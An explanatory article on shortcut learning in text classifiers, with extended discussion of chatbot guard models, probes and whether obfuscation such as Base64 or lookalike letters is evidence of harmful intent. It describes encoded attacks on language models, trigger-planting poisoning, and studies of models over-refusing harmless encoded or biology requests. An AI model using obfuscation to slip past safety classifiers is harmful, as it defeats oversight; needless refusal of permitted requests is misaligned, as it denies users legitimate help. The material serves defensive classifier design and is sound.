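# Spurious Surface Features in Text Classifiers: Language, Character Obfuscation and Other Cues

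## What text classifiers do and what cues they can use

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set. A spam filter labels email as spam or not spam, and a chatbot's safety classifier labels requests as harmful or harmless. Developers build nearly all current classifiers by machine learning. They collect thousands of correctly labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels, without anyone writing down the rule it applies.

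The developers want the label to depend on the text's meaning, which here is whatever the text says or asks that determines the correct label under their labelling rules. But every text also has surface features, such as its language, spelling, layout and word choice, which can change while the meaning stays the same. If a surface feature happens to correlate with the label in the training examples, a classifier can score well by relying on it, but it will then mislabel texts where the correlation doesn't hold. Researchers call such a misleading association a spurious correlation, and they call it a shortcut when a trained classifier uses it.

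### From text to verdict

Most current text classifiers are built on language models, which process text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words or fragments of words. A common English word may be one token, while a misspelt version may break into three or four. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list using the tokens around it. These lists, called activations, carry information about the text's topic and intent, mixed together with information about its language, tone and format.

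A weighted sum is the simplest way to get from activations to a verdict. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, end their detector with this step. It takes a list of numbers u computed from the activations, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds a constant b:

s = w · u + b

The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), then converts s to a score between 0 and 1. The number s is the log-odds of the label, ln(p / (1 − p)), measured in nats. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a score of 0.9 (odds of nine to one) has log-odds of about 2.2. Log-odds are useful because they separate scores that look alike as probabilities, such as 0.99 (4.6 nats) and 0.9999 (9.2 nats). Finally, the operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it.

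A classifier has to combine information from the many tokens in a message, and the method it uses strongly affects its accuracy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares several methods in detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks. A detector that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attack prompts. It missed 99.1% of attacks that the researchers had placed in very long prompts full of ordinary code, because averaging dilutes the signal from a few harmful tokens. A detector that used the highest-scoring tokens missed only 0.4% of those long attacks, but it wrongly flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the averaging detector.

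The team had trained both detectors only on short prompts. A distribution shift is a difference between the texts a classifier was trained on and the texts it later receives. The shift can be in prompt length, or in language, as when a filter trained on English receives Portuguese.

### Probes, fine-tuned classifiers and prompted guard models

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on the activations of a language model while leaving the model itself unchanged. Many probes are just the weighted sum above. They add little computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway to answer the user. The detector of Alfano and colleagues is a more elaborate probe that keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, but it has only about 350,000 adjustable numbers, compared with hundreds of billions in the language model. The team set it to flag at most 5% of benign validation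 conversations. It then caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a second language model that monitored the text caught 72.7%.

Fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier by changing the model's own weights so that it outputs the label. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) kept the first 18 layers of a 32-layer language model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with two small output layers, one for users' requests and one for the assistant's responses. They then trained the whole model on about 60,000 labelled records and another 107,000 scored by a larger model. The classifier gives each text 14 scores, one per category of harm.

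Both of these systems are guard models, which are classifiers that decide whether a prompt, a response or an AI agent's action is safe. With a prompted guard model, the developer instead puts a written policy into the prompt along with the text, and a language model writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two openly available models of this type and explained how they differ from traditional classifiers. A traditional classifier is never given the policy and has to learn it indirectly, from what the unsafe examples have in common and what distinguishes them from the safe ones.

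If most of the unsafe training examples are in one language or contain odd spellings, a classifier can learn to treat language or spelling as a sign that a text is unsafe. A written policy should reduce this risk, since it states what the label is about, but the guard model that applies the policy was also trained on examples and can still pick up such cues. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still be more accurate than its policy-reading models, which are also slower and more expensive to run. Some developers therefore combine the two approaches. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a prompted language model, which gave fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

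### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. If 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful, a classifier that flags 40 of the harmful messages and 19 of the 950 harmless ones has a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones.

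Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers often report the AUC. This is the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful texts caught against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Classifiers with similar summary scores can perform very differently when false positives are limited. Ovalle and colleagues compared their classifier with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general language model prompted with the same policy. On users' requests, the two had almost the same F1 (88.8% and 88.5%), a measure that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that were correct. When each system was allowed to flag at most 5% of safe requests, their classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful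 ones, while the prompted model caught 46.6%. The prompted model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so raising its threshold enough to meet the limit also removes many true detections.

How much each kind of error matters depends on the use. Google's teaching page *ROC and AUC* gives the example of a spam filter for a business that would rather see some spam than lose an important email. When companies review chatbot logs, false positives take up reviewers' time. Where a classifier blocks requests live, false positives affect ordinary users, and Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Anthropic instead accepted more false positives with its Claude Fable 5 model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably benign cybersecurity requests that the company blocks on purpose to miss fewer dangerous ones.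 Anthropic also launched the model with nearly all biology questions blocked, for fear of helping someone make a weapon. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), after an update that August, biology questions sent users to a weaker model about 85% less often.

### The two-by-two grid

Suppose a team wants a classifier that separates passages containing computer code from ordinary prose. It gathers examples, and by some accident of collection every passage with code is in Spanish and every passage of prose is in English. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a write-up on LessWrong, uses this case to introduce its experiments. With one surface feature (language) and one feature that the label is supposed to track (code or prose), there are four possible kinds of text:

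| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | in training, label X | not in training |
| Prose | not in training, correct label Y | in training, label Y |

The correct label for English code, the other missing kind, is X. "Meaning" here refers loosely to the difference between code and prose, which this classifier is meant to detect. For a program that identifies languages, the language would be the meaning, and the difference between code and prose would be a surface feature.

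Suppose every training example is either Spanish code labelled X or English prose labelled Y. A classifier could label all of them correctly by assigning X to anything in Spanish, to anything that contains code, or only to text with both features. Training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence for any one of these rules over the others. A new test set collected in the same way would not help, because it would also contain only Spanish code and English prose. The rules disagree only on the two missing kinds of text, Spanish prose and English code. Spanish prose, for example, is labelled X under the first rule and Y under the second.

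So the experimenters test the classifier on those two cells, Spanish prose and English code, and measure how strongly it follows language or code. Suppose it assigns label X a probability of 0.98 on Spanish prose and label Y a probability of 0.95 on English code. Both answers follow language, with log-odds of 3.9 and 2.9 nats, which average 3.4. A negative average would mean that the classifier followed code. In the actual experiment, the fine-tuned model followed language.

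Real collections are rarely this clean, but a partial correlation is almost as harmful. If 980 of 1,000 training texts fall in the two matching cells and 20 in the others, the language rule is right on 98% of the texts and wrong on all 20 that could expose it. It will also score about 98% on a test set with the same mixture, so a team could easily mistake it for a good classifier.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022) shows that a classifier can get a perfect test score by relying on a spurious cue. The researchers inserted two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some of a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment. Wherever both words appeared, their order determined the label, whatever the review said. A classifier trained on the mix of altered and original reviews reached 100% accuracy on test reviews altered in the same way. A similar classifier trained only on the original reviews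 did no better than chance on the altered test reviews, so the first classifier's perfect score showed that it had learned to use the nonsense words.

Researchers can run the same check on single texts with a counterfactual pair, which is two texts that differ in only one chosen respect. A request for help with a phishing email and its faithful Spanish translation differ only in surface, so a classifier should give both the same verdict. "How do I get into my own email account?" and "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" are worded almost identically but differ in meaning, so the verdict may well need to change.

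Another approach is to look inside the model. A single number in an activation typically responds to several unrelated things, which makes a probe's weights hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts each activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. The aim is for each feature to represent one recognisable thing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Some features may respond to a single language, and *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) looks for them. A harmfulness classifier that gave a large weight to a feature for Spanish would be suspect.

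### A short history of shortcut learning

The idea is older than machine learning. Clever Hans, a horse known to early writers on animal behaviour, appeared to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioner's facial expression. Machine-learning researchers borrowed his name for the problem, and have also written about it as shortcuts, spurious correlations and confounders, with little contact between the groups. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, proposes a common set of definitions for this work.

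For text, a turning point came in 2018 with work on natural language inference. In this task, a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the standard datasets, one of each kind for every premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, a classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which gives about 34% accuracy. Their classifier got 67% on the SNLI dataset and about 53% on MultiNLI.

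The workers' habits explained much of this. To write a contradiction, they used words like "no", "never" and "nobody". To write a sentence that definitely followed from the one they were given, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and kept the sentence short. Such traces are known as annotation artefacts. Some of these artefacts apparently came from the instructions, whose sample answer changed two dogs in a field to animals outdoors.

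To test whether full-scale models use the cues in the data, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples their hypothesis-only classifier had got right and examples it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the model used the cues but doesn't prove it, since the second group may also be harder for other reasons. It does show that the model's overall accuracy of 86.5% overstated its ability.

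Two years later, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many such failures, in vision as well as language, were one phenomenon. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differs systematically from it. In their toy example, which has the same logic as the Spanish code, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape, position and the number of white pixels all gave the right answer. The network learned position, and it could only guess once the experimenters moved the shapes around.

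The problem persists in much larger language models. In February 2026 Fomin trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but dropped to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training and used only for testing. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, addresses the gap left by the 2018 work by first looking for suspicious correlations in the data, then testing which of them the trained model relies on.

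## When a correlation between text and label is spurious

The correlation between language and label in the example of Spanish code and English prose was plainly spurious, since it came from how the data happened to be collected. Other cases are harder to judge, partly because researchers mean different things by "spurious". In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other and they vary together by chance or through some third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that defined the term causally. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it doesn't hold on new data (44% of papers) or isn't relevant to the task (36%). Some used the term for correlations that cause social harm (28%) or that a person wouldn't use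 (18%).

A correlation can be spurious by one of these standards but not by another. Tidal range correlates with night-time brightness because the moon affects both. That correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and someone could use it to predict the tides.

A guard model that labels chatbot requests as harmful or harmless might respond to whether a request is in Portuguese, is encoded in Base64 (a standard 64-character code that anyone can reverse), contains the word "kill", or uses a dialect spelling such as the Scots "dinnae" for "don't". Whether a correlation between one of these features and harm is spurious depends on how "spurious" is defined.

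### Definitions based on correlation alone

*UNMASK* uses a purely statistical definition. A label y and an attribute a are spuriously correlated if, in the training data,

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

If 10% of all training requests are harmful but 30% of the Portuguese ones are, Portuguese meets this definition. A researcher can check this by counting, without judging what the feature means. But "kill" would also meet the definition, because people really do use the word more often in harmful requests, so *UNMASK* uses the definition only to collect candidates for its later tests. In the MultiNLI dataset, for example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. The method can also discard features that are so common within a label that they may be part of what the label means.

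Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, accept the conclusion that looks like a flaw. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

They argue that tasks that require language understanding are of this kind, so every correlation between a label and a single word is spurious, even for "amazing" in a film review. A competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and judges the sentence as a whole. A value of 0.5 would make little sense for harmful requests, which are rare, but Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that the label's overall frequency can replace it. The condition is then equivalent to a dataset having none of the spurious correlations that *UNMASK* counts.

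Real datasets almost never satisfy the condition, and Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of human bias to explain why. Imagine that someone draws reviews from a perfectly balanced source, but throws out a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. For every positive review with the word that gets in, only 1 − r negative ones do. The share of "amazing" reviews that are positive is therefore

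1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the share is two thirds. The share doesn't depend on the number of reviews, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias in place and only makes it easier to detect. A share of 52% is 0.4 standard errors from 50% with 100 examples, and 4 standard errors with 10,000.

When the team ran a strict version of this test on the SNLI inference dataset, very many words failed it, including "for" and "to". Classifiers had learned some of this bias. The researchers gave a classifier trained on SNLI inputs of just one word, and compared the 50 most skewed words for each label with the 50 least skewed. The most skewed words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, and the classifier may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

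Under this definition, each of the four features of the guard model's requests is spurious whenever the rate of harm among requests with that feature differs from the average. It is hard to accept that "kill" is spurious if the aim is a filter that works. Gardner and colleagues concede that, in sentiment classification, using "amazing" helps someone who wants accurate labels and misleads only someone who wants to know whether a machine understands language. A company that runs a guard model wants accurate labels, but it also faces people who can choose their words to avoid detection, so it has more reason than a film site to worry about a classifier that relies on single words.

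*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) uses a dataset of four texts to show that the definition is also too narrow in one respect. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A classifier could still memorise the pairs and then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs would prevent this, but the same problem arises with combinations of three words, then four. A dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text would contain nothing for a classifier to learn.

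Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing all these correlations is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information is right to assume so. By the same reasoning, a guard model should have a default reading of "kill" when a request gives little context.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the problem through what a classifier does when the text changes. They write Z for a property that should not affect the verdict, such as the language of a request. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, leaving aside cases with probability zero,

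f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A request should then get the same score in Portuguese as in English, and in Scots spelling as in standard spelling. But replacing "kill" with "greet" in "How do I kill my neighbour?" changes what the person is asking, so its score may change. These answers match most people's intuitions only because the analyst decided beforehand what to include in Z. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that each analyst must judge whether a given dependence is spurious for each application.

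They describe two ways in which Z and the label can become correlated without either affecting the other. One is confounding, in which both have a common cause. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and also more likely to mark other reviews as helpful, so positive reviews would tend to be the ones marked helpful. The other is selection, in which a text's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Z and the label. If a company kept Portuguese requests only when a moderator had reported them, nearly all its Portuguese examples would be harmful, even if most Portuguese requests are harmless.

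Both kinds of correlation can change when a classifier goes into use. In one experiment, the team trained BERT, an early language model, to predict whether readers had found Amazon reviews helpful. In the training data, positive reviews were less likely to be helpful. As the team reversed that correlation in the test data, accuracy fell steeply and ended up worse than chance. Classifiers trained with a penalty for depending on sentiment lost less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

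Invariance can also throw away useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A classifier that is invariant to sentiment can't use the extra detail, because the detail depends on the reviewer's sentiment, even though detailed reviews are more helpful everywhere. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant classifier is therefore not always the one that does best in the worst case. Under some further conditions, the two coincide when the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the parts of the text Z influences add no information about the label once Z and the rest of the text are known.

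Invariance alone doesn't make a classifier good, since one that labels every request harmless is invariant to every change in the text. In an experiment on natural language inference, too strong a penalty produced a classifier that gave every example the same label. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the correct label.

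### Informative words that don't matter, and uninformative words that do

Eisenstein shows that a word can be informative about the label without affecting it, and can affect the label without being informative about it. Suppose that reviewers write sentences such as "the pizza was delicious", and that they tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up (1 + α)/4 of the data, and the other two combinations each make up (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, then 80% of pizza reviews are positive, so "pizza" is highly informative. Yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" doesn't change a review's sentiment. Portuguese is likewise informative without affecting the label if most of the Portuguese examples in a guard model's training data happen to be harmful.

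For the opposite case, suppose that these four kinds of review are equally common:

| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| "was" | positive | negative |
| "wasn't" | negative | positive |

Each word in the table appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so a search for correlations between single words and sentiment would find nothing. But changing any one of these words reverses the sentiment.

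The balance in this table breaks if negation is even slightly more common in negative reviews, because some word then becomes informative. A realistic grammar would have to satisfy many more such conditions to keep every word uninformative. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in real data will correlate with the label, and that identifying the correlations that threaten a classifier requires knowledge of the task. The correlations to remove are those where a feature is informative in the data but changing it would not change the correct label.

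People seem able to make this judgement for many words. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) asked two annotators whether a word would, all else being equal, help to determine a sentence's label. The annotators generally agreed, with raw agreement of 96% in one reported case. "Spielberg" correlates with positive film reviews but doesn't make a review positive, whereas "wonderful" does. Similarly, the names of ethnic groups can correlate with toxicity labels because those groups are often targets of abuse, but naming a group doesn't make a comment toxic.

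A yes-or-no answer is too crude for "kill", however, because the word matters in some requests and not in others. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities instead. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one in question. In film reviews, the title "Titanic" scores low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. In language inference, "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient.

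Like "not", the word "kill" can be necessary for a label without being sufficient. Replacing it with most other words would make "How do I kill my neighbour?" harmless, but adding it to a question about a frozen computer program seldom makes that question harmful. A guard model should therefore use the word together with its context. Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance, so a developer who tried to make a guard model ignore "kill" would probably make it worse.

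### The task and the origin of the correlation

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* assumes that a set of features is relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and defines a spurious correlation as any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set. The definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation, so even a perfect one can be spurious.

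The survey then sorts spurious correlations by where they come from. Its main example is a classifier that separates photographs of waterbirds from photographs of landbirds. The correlation between bird and background is world-induced, because waterbirds spend more time on water. If only the waterbird photographs carried a photographer's signature, that correlation would be sampling-induced, because it would exist only in the dataset. A more representative sample would remove the signature problem but not the background problem. A sampling-induced correlation might even be deliberate, as when an attacker plants training examples that link a trigger to a chosen label.

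Whether a feature is relevant still depends on what the developers want, as with the program that identifies languages. Very common words such as "the" and "you" are a borderline case. Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, treat them as shortcuts when they estimate how much real linguistic knowledge a task requires. But they acknowledge that these words can identify who is speaking, which some tasks may depend on.

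The table applies the definitions to the four features of the guard model's requests.

| Feature | Correlation alone (*UNMASK*, Gardner and colleagues) | Invariance (Veitch and colleagues) | Task and origin (*Navigating Shortcuts*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Spurious if the rate of harm differs from the average | Spurious, since translation should not change the verdict | Spurious, and sampling-induced if collectors looked for Portuguese attacks |
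| Base64 | Same | Spurious if only the content of the request counts | Depends on the policy; the origin may be attackers' habits, the sampling, or both |
| "Kill" | Same | Not spurious where replacing it changes the request | Relevant, so not spurious |
| Scots spelling | Same | Spurious, since respelling should not change the verdict | Spurious, and perhaps due to labellers who misread the dialect |

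### Whether obfuscation is fair evidence of bad intent

Base64 is difficult because people sometimes use it to hide what they are asking. It is one form of character obfuscation, which means altering a text's characters, spacing or encoding so that it looks different to a machine while a reader or a decoder can still recover it. The case for counting obfuscation against a request has two premises and a conclusion:

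1. A guard model should estimate how likely a request is to be harmful, using all the evidence available.
2. People with harmful requests obfuscate them more often than other people do, so obfuscation raises the probability of harm.
3. A guard model should therefore count obfuscation as evidence of harm.

Computer security has long had a version of this argument. Many malicious programs are "packed", meaning their code is compressed or scrambled until they run. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) cites a figure that 92% of packed programs hide harmful behaviour. But legitimate developers also pack programs to speed up downloads or protect their code from copying. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) states that obfuscation may itself indicate malware, but that detecting packing is not enough to infer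 malice.

Some invented figures show how both can be true. Suppose that 0.1% of chatbot requests are harmful, and that 20% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones arrive in encoded form. A million requests would then divide as follows:

| | Encoded | Plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |

Encoding is 40 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, so premise 2 holds. But only 200 of the 5,195 encoded requests are harmful, or about 3.85%. The log-odds that a request is harmful start at −6.9 nats because harmful requests are rare. Encoding adds 3.7 nats (the natural logarithm of 40), which raises them to −3.2, still far below even odds.

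The share of encoded requests that are harmful would be very different in a balanced training dataset. Suppose developers collect 1,000 harmful requests, 200 of them encoded, and 1,000 harmless ones. If they draw the harmless requests at random from real traffic, about five will be encoded, so 200 of the 205 encoded examples (97.6%) will be harmful. The developers know they made harm far more common than it is in real traffic, so they can correct for this by subtracting 6.9 nats from every score.

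But if the harmless requests come from a source that contains no encoded text, every encoded example in the data is harmful, and encoding looks like a certain sign of harm. Correcting for the base rate doesn't help, because the data don't show how often innocent people encode their requests, so the true ratio could be 40 or 4,000.

Malware classifiers have run into this problem. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) warns that a model can easily learn that packed files are malicious, because most of the packed files in the training data are. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) found that the top-ranked features in such classifiers were mostly traces of packing, file metadata and fragments of text strings, with little connection to malicious behaviour. Better data can help. The 2020 survey describes a large study in which classifiers could separate harmful from harmless programs even when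 both were packed, provided that the training data covered the packing tools properly and the tools weren't too new.

Benchmarks of encoded attacks on language models also usually contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses anything encoded gets an excellent score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, added harmless requests on similar topics and replaced letters in both sets with lookalikes from other alphabets. They tested four small chat models, which answer or refuse requests and are not dedicated classifiers, but the same question arises. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With the altered letters, it refused 99% of both sets. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful altered requests but only 30% of the harmless ones, a difference that a test with only harmful requests would not have shown.

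The attack's instructions, which tell the model that the text is encoded and ask it to work with the encoding, also caused refusals. When Zhang and colleagues put those instructions around ordinary, readable text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. Refusal rates also varied with the type of alteration. With bold mathematical letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. The researchers take no position on whether refusing all such text is the right policy, but their results show that a high refusal rate on encoded attacks is not evidence that a model can recognise harm in encoded text.

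Premise 2 also depends on how attackers behave, which can change. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers had begun to design emails to get past statistical filters by adding innocent words or using fewer incriminating ones. In the invented example, suppose attackers learn that encoding counts against them and now encode only 1% of harmful requests. Encoding is then only twice as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, and about 0.2% of encoded requests are harmful. If a guard model kept its old weight on encoding, almost all the users it penalised for encoding would be innocent.

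Obfuscation still has some value as evidence when attackers adapt, though their adaptation is a good reason to keep measuring how much. Attackers who give up encoding have to send text that is easier for the classifier to read, which helps the defender. Graham also found that the spammers' tricks weren't working yet, and his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

The burden on innocent users is more serious. With the original figures, blocking all encoded requests would stop about 25 harmless requests for every harmful one and still miss 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests. Much of this burden would probably fall on a few groups, such as programmers who paste encoded data while fixing a bug. They can often paste the decoded text instead. People who write in Portuguese or Scots can't switch so easily, and the argument applies equally well to them. If attackers ran a large campaign in Portuguese,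 a request in Portuguese would be more likely to be harmful.

Someone who accepts the argument for Base64 but rejects it for Portuguese therefore needs another premise. That premise could be that a system shouldn't count people's language against them, even when this would make it slightly more accurate. This is a moral claim about who should be harmed by errors, and it corresponds to the concern with social harm that Bell and Wang found in 28% of papers.

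Premise 1 is also ambiguous, because "harmful" can describe either the request or the sender's intentions. If the policy concerns only what a request asks for, the label depends only on the decoded text, so a request for a bread recipe is harmless even in Base64. Obfuscation is useful evidence mainly when the system can't decode the text, or when the decoded text is ambiguous and the policy considers the sender's likely purpose. A question about how to open a particular kind of lock might be an example of the second case.

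Even then, evidence of harm is not yet a reason to block. If the only choice is between blocking and allowing a request, blocking has the lower expected cost when the probability of harm is above

C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

where each C is the cost of that error. If a missed harmful request is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9.1%, and an encoded request at 3.85% should go through. If it is 50 times as costly, the cut-off is about 2%, and the same request should be blocked.

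Operators usually have other choices, too. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* notes that a security system can unpack a packed program as well as treat it with more suspicion, and describes systems that use a quick test for packing to decide which programs to send to an unpacker. Chatbot filters that measure obfuscation directly could similarly send Base64 requests to a decoder so that the guard model can judge the decoded text.

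## Which of two competing features a classifier learns

When two features fit the training labels equally well, as language and code did in the earlier example, the labels don't determine which one a classifier learns. But training favours some features over others, and researchers can often predict which.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties that affect which feature a classifier learns. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they generated artificial data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right no more often than that. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal.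 In other runs, they made the core feature less available, without destroying it, by passing it through layers of a random network.

The study compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have used the shortcut to some extent. When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks.

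For a simplified two-layer network, the team derived a formula for the trade-off. The network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

In this formula, a is a feature's amplification and μ measures its predictivity. μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 0.52 for one that is right 70% of the time. The formula therefore predicts that a classifier will learn the 70% feature over the 90% feature once the 70% feature's amplification is about 2.4 times as large.

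How much of the input a feature occupies also affects whether a classifier learns it. Hermann and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape indicating the label. The classifier favoured the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was more reliable. A text's language is like the larger circle because it affects nearly every word, while a lie may occupy a single clause.

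*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison for text. The team inserted the word "honestly" into short texts labelled by emotion, never in neutral texts, always in excited ones, and at intermediate rates for amusement and joy. In a second version, they used the same rates but chose at random from 15 phrases with a similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking". The single word was as predictive as the varied phrases but easier to pick up. BERT scored 91% on test data with either cue. When the team reversed the correlation, BERT's accuracy fell to 20% with the single word and 50% with the varied phrases.

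### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple decision rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that a classifier needs to make full use of the feature. If all the positive examples have high values of the feature and all the negative ones have low values, one piece separates them. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, the classifier needs four pieces.

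Researchers trained networks on data that contained one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. When they shuffled the simple feature's values among the test examples, accuracy fell to 50%. Shuffling all the complex features instead made no difference, so the networks had learned to use only the simple feature. Networks trained on pictures that paired a handwritten 0 with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck likewise classified by the digit. The preference for the simple feature persisted in artificial data where noise limited that feature to 95% accuracy while the complex ones remained perfect.

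One explanation is that networks learn rules in roughly increasing order of complexity during training. They learn the simple rule first, and if it already fits the labels, little error remains to drive further learning.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this idea to predict how much data a network needs before it abandons a shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The learner first pays to write down its rule, then pays again for every label that the rule predicts poorly:

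total cost = L + N × D

A shortcut has a smaller length in bits, L, than a rule based on meaning, but it wastes more bits per label on average, D. The learner should switch to the rule based on meaning when the number of training examples, N, exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

In the earlier case, language gives the right label for 98% of the training texts, so a classifier that uses only language needs an average of 0.14 extra bits to encode each label. If a rule for recognising code makes no mistakes but takes 5,000 more bits to write down than the language rule, it gives the shorter total description after about 35,000 examples. If language predicts the label perfectly, the language rule needs no extra bits, and more data of the same kind will not make the learner switch to the code rule.

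Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured pictures of handwritten digits and found that networks changed features in the order it predicts. They also found that, with enough data, networks can benefit from learning complicated cues that reveal where each example came from, even though these cues may be useless elsewhere. Simplicity bias protects against such cues when data is limited.

The bias may be especially strong in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compared transformers with plainer networks on artificial data. It found that transformers are better at learning from noisy data but have trouble learning complex, highly predictive features, even with a lot of data and training.

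### Gradient starvation

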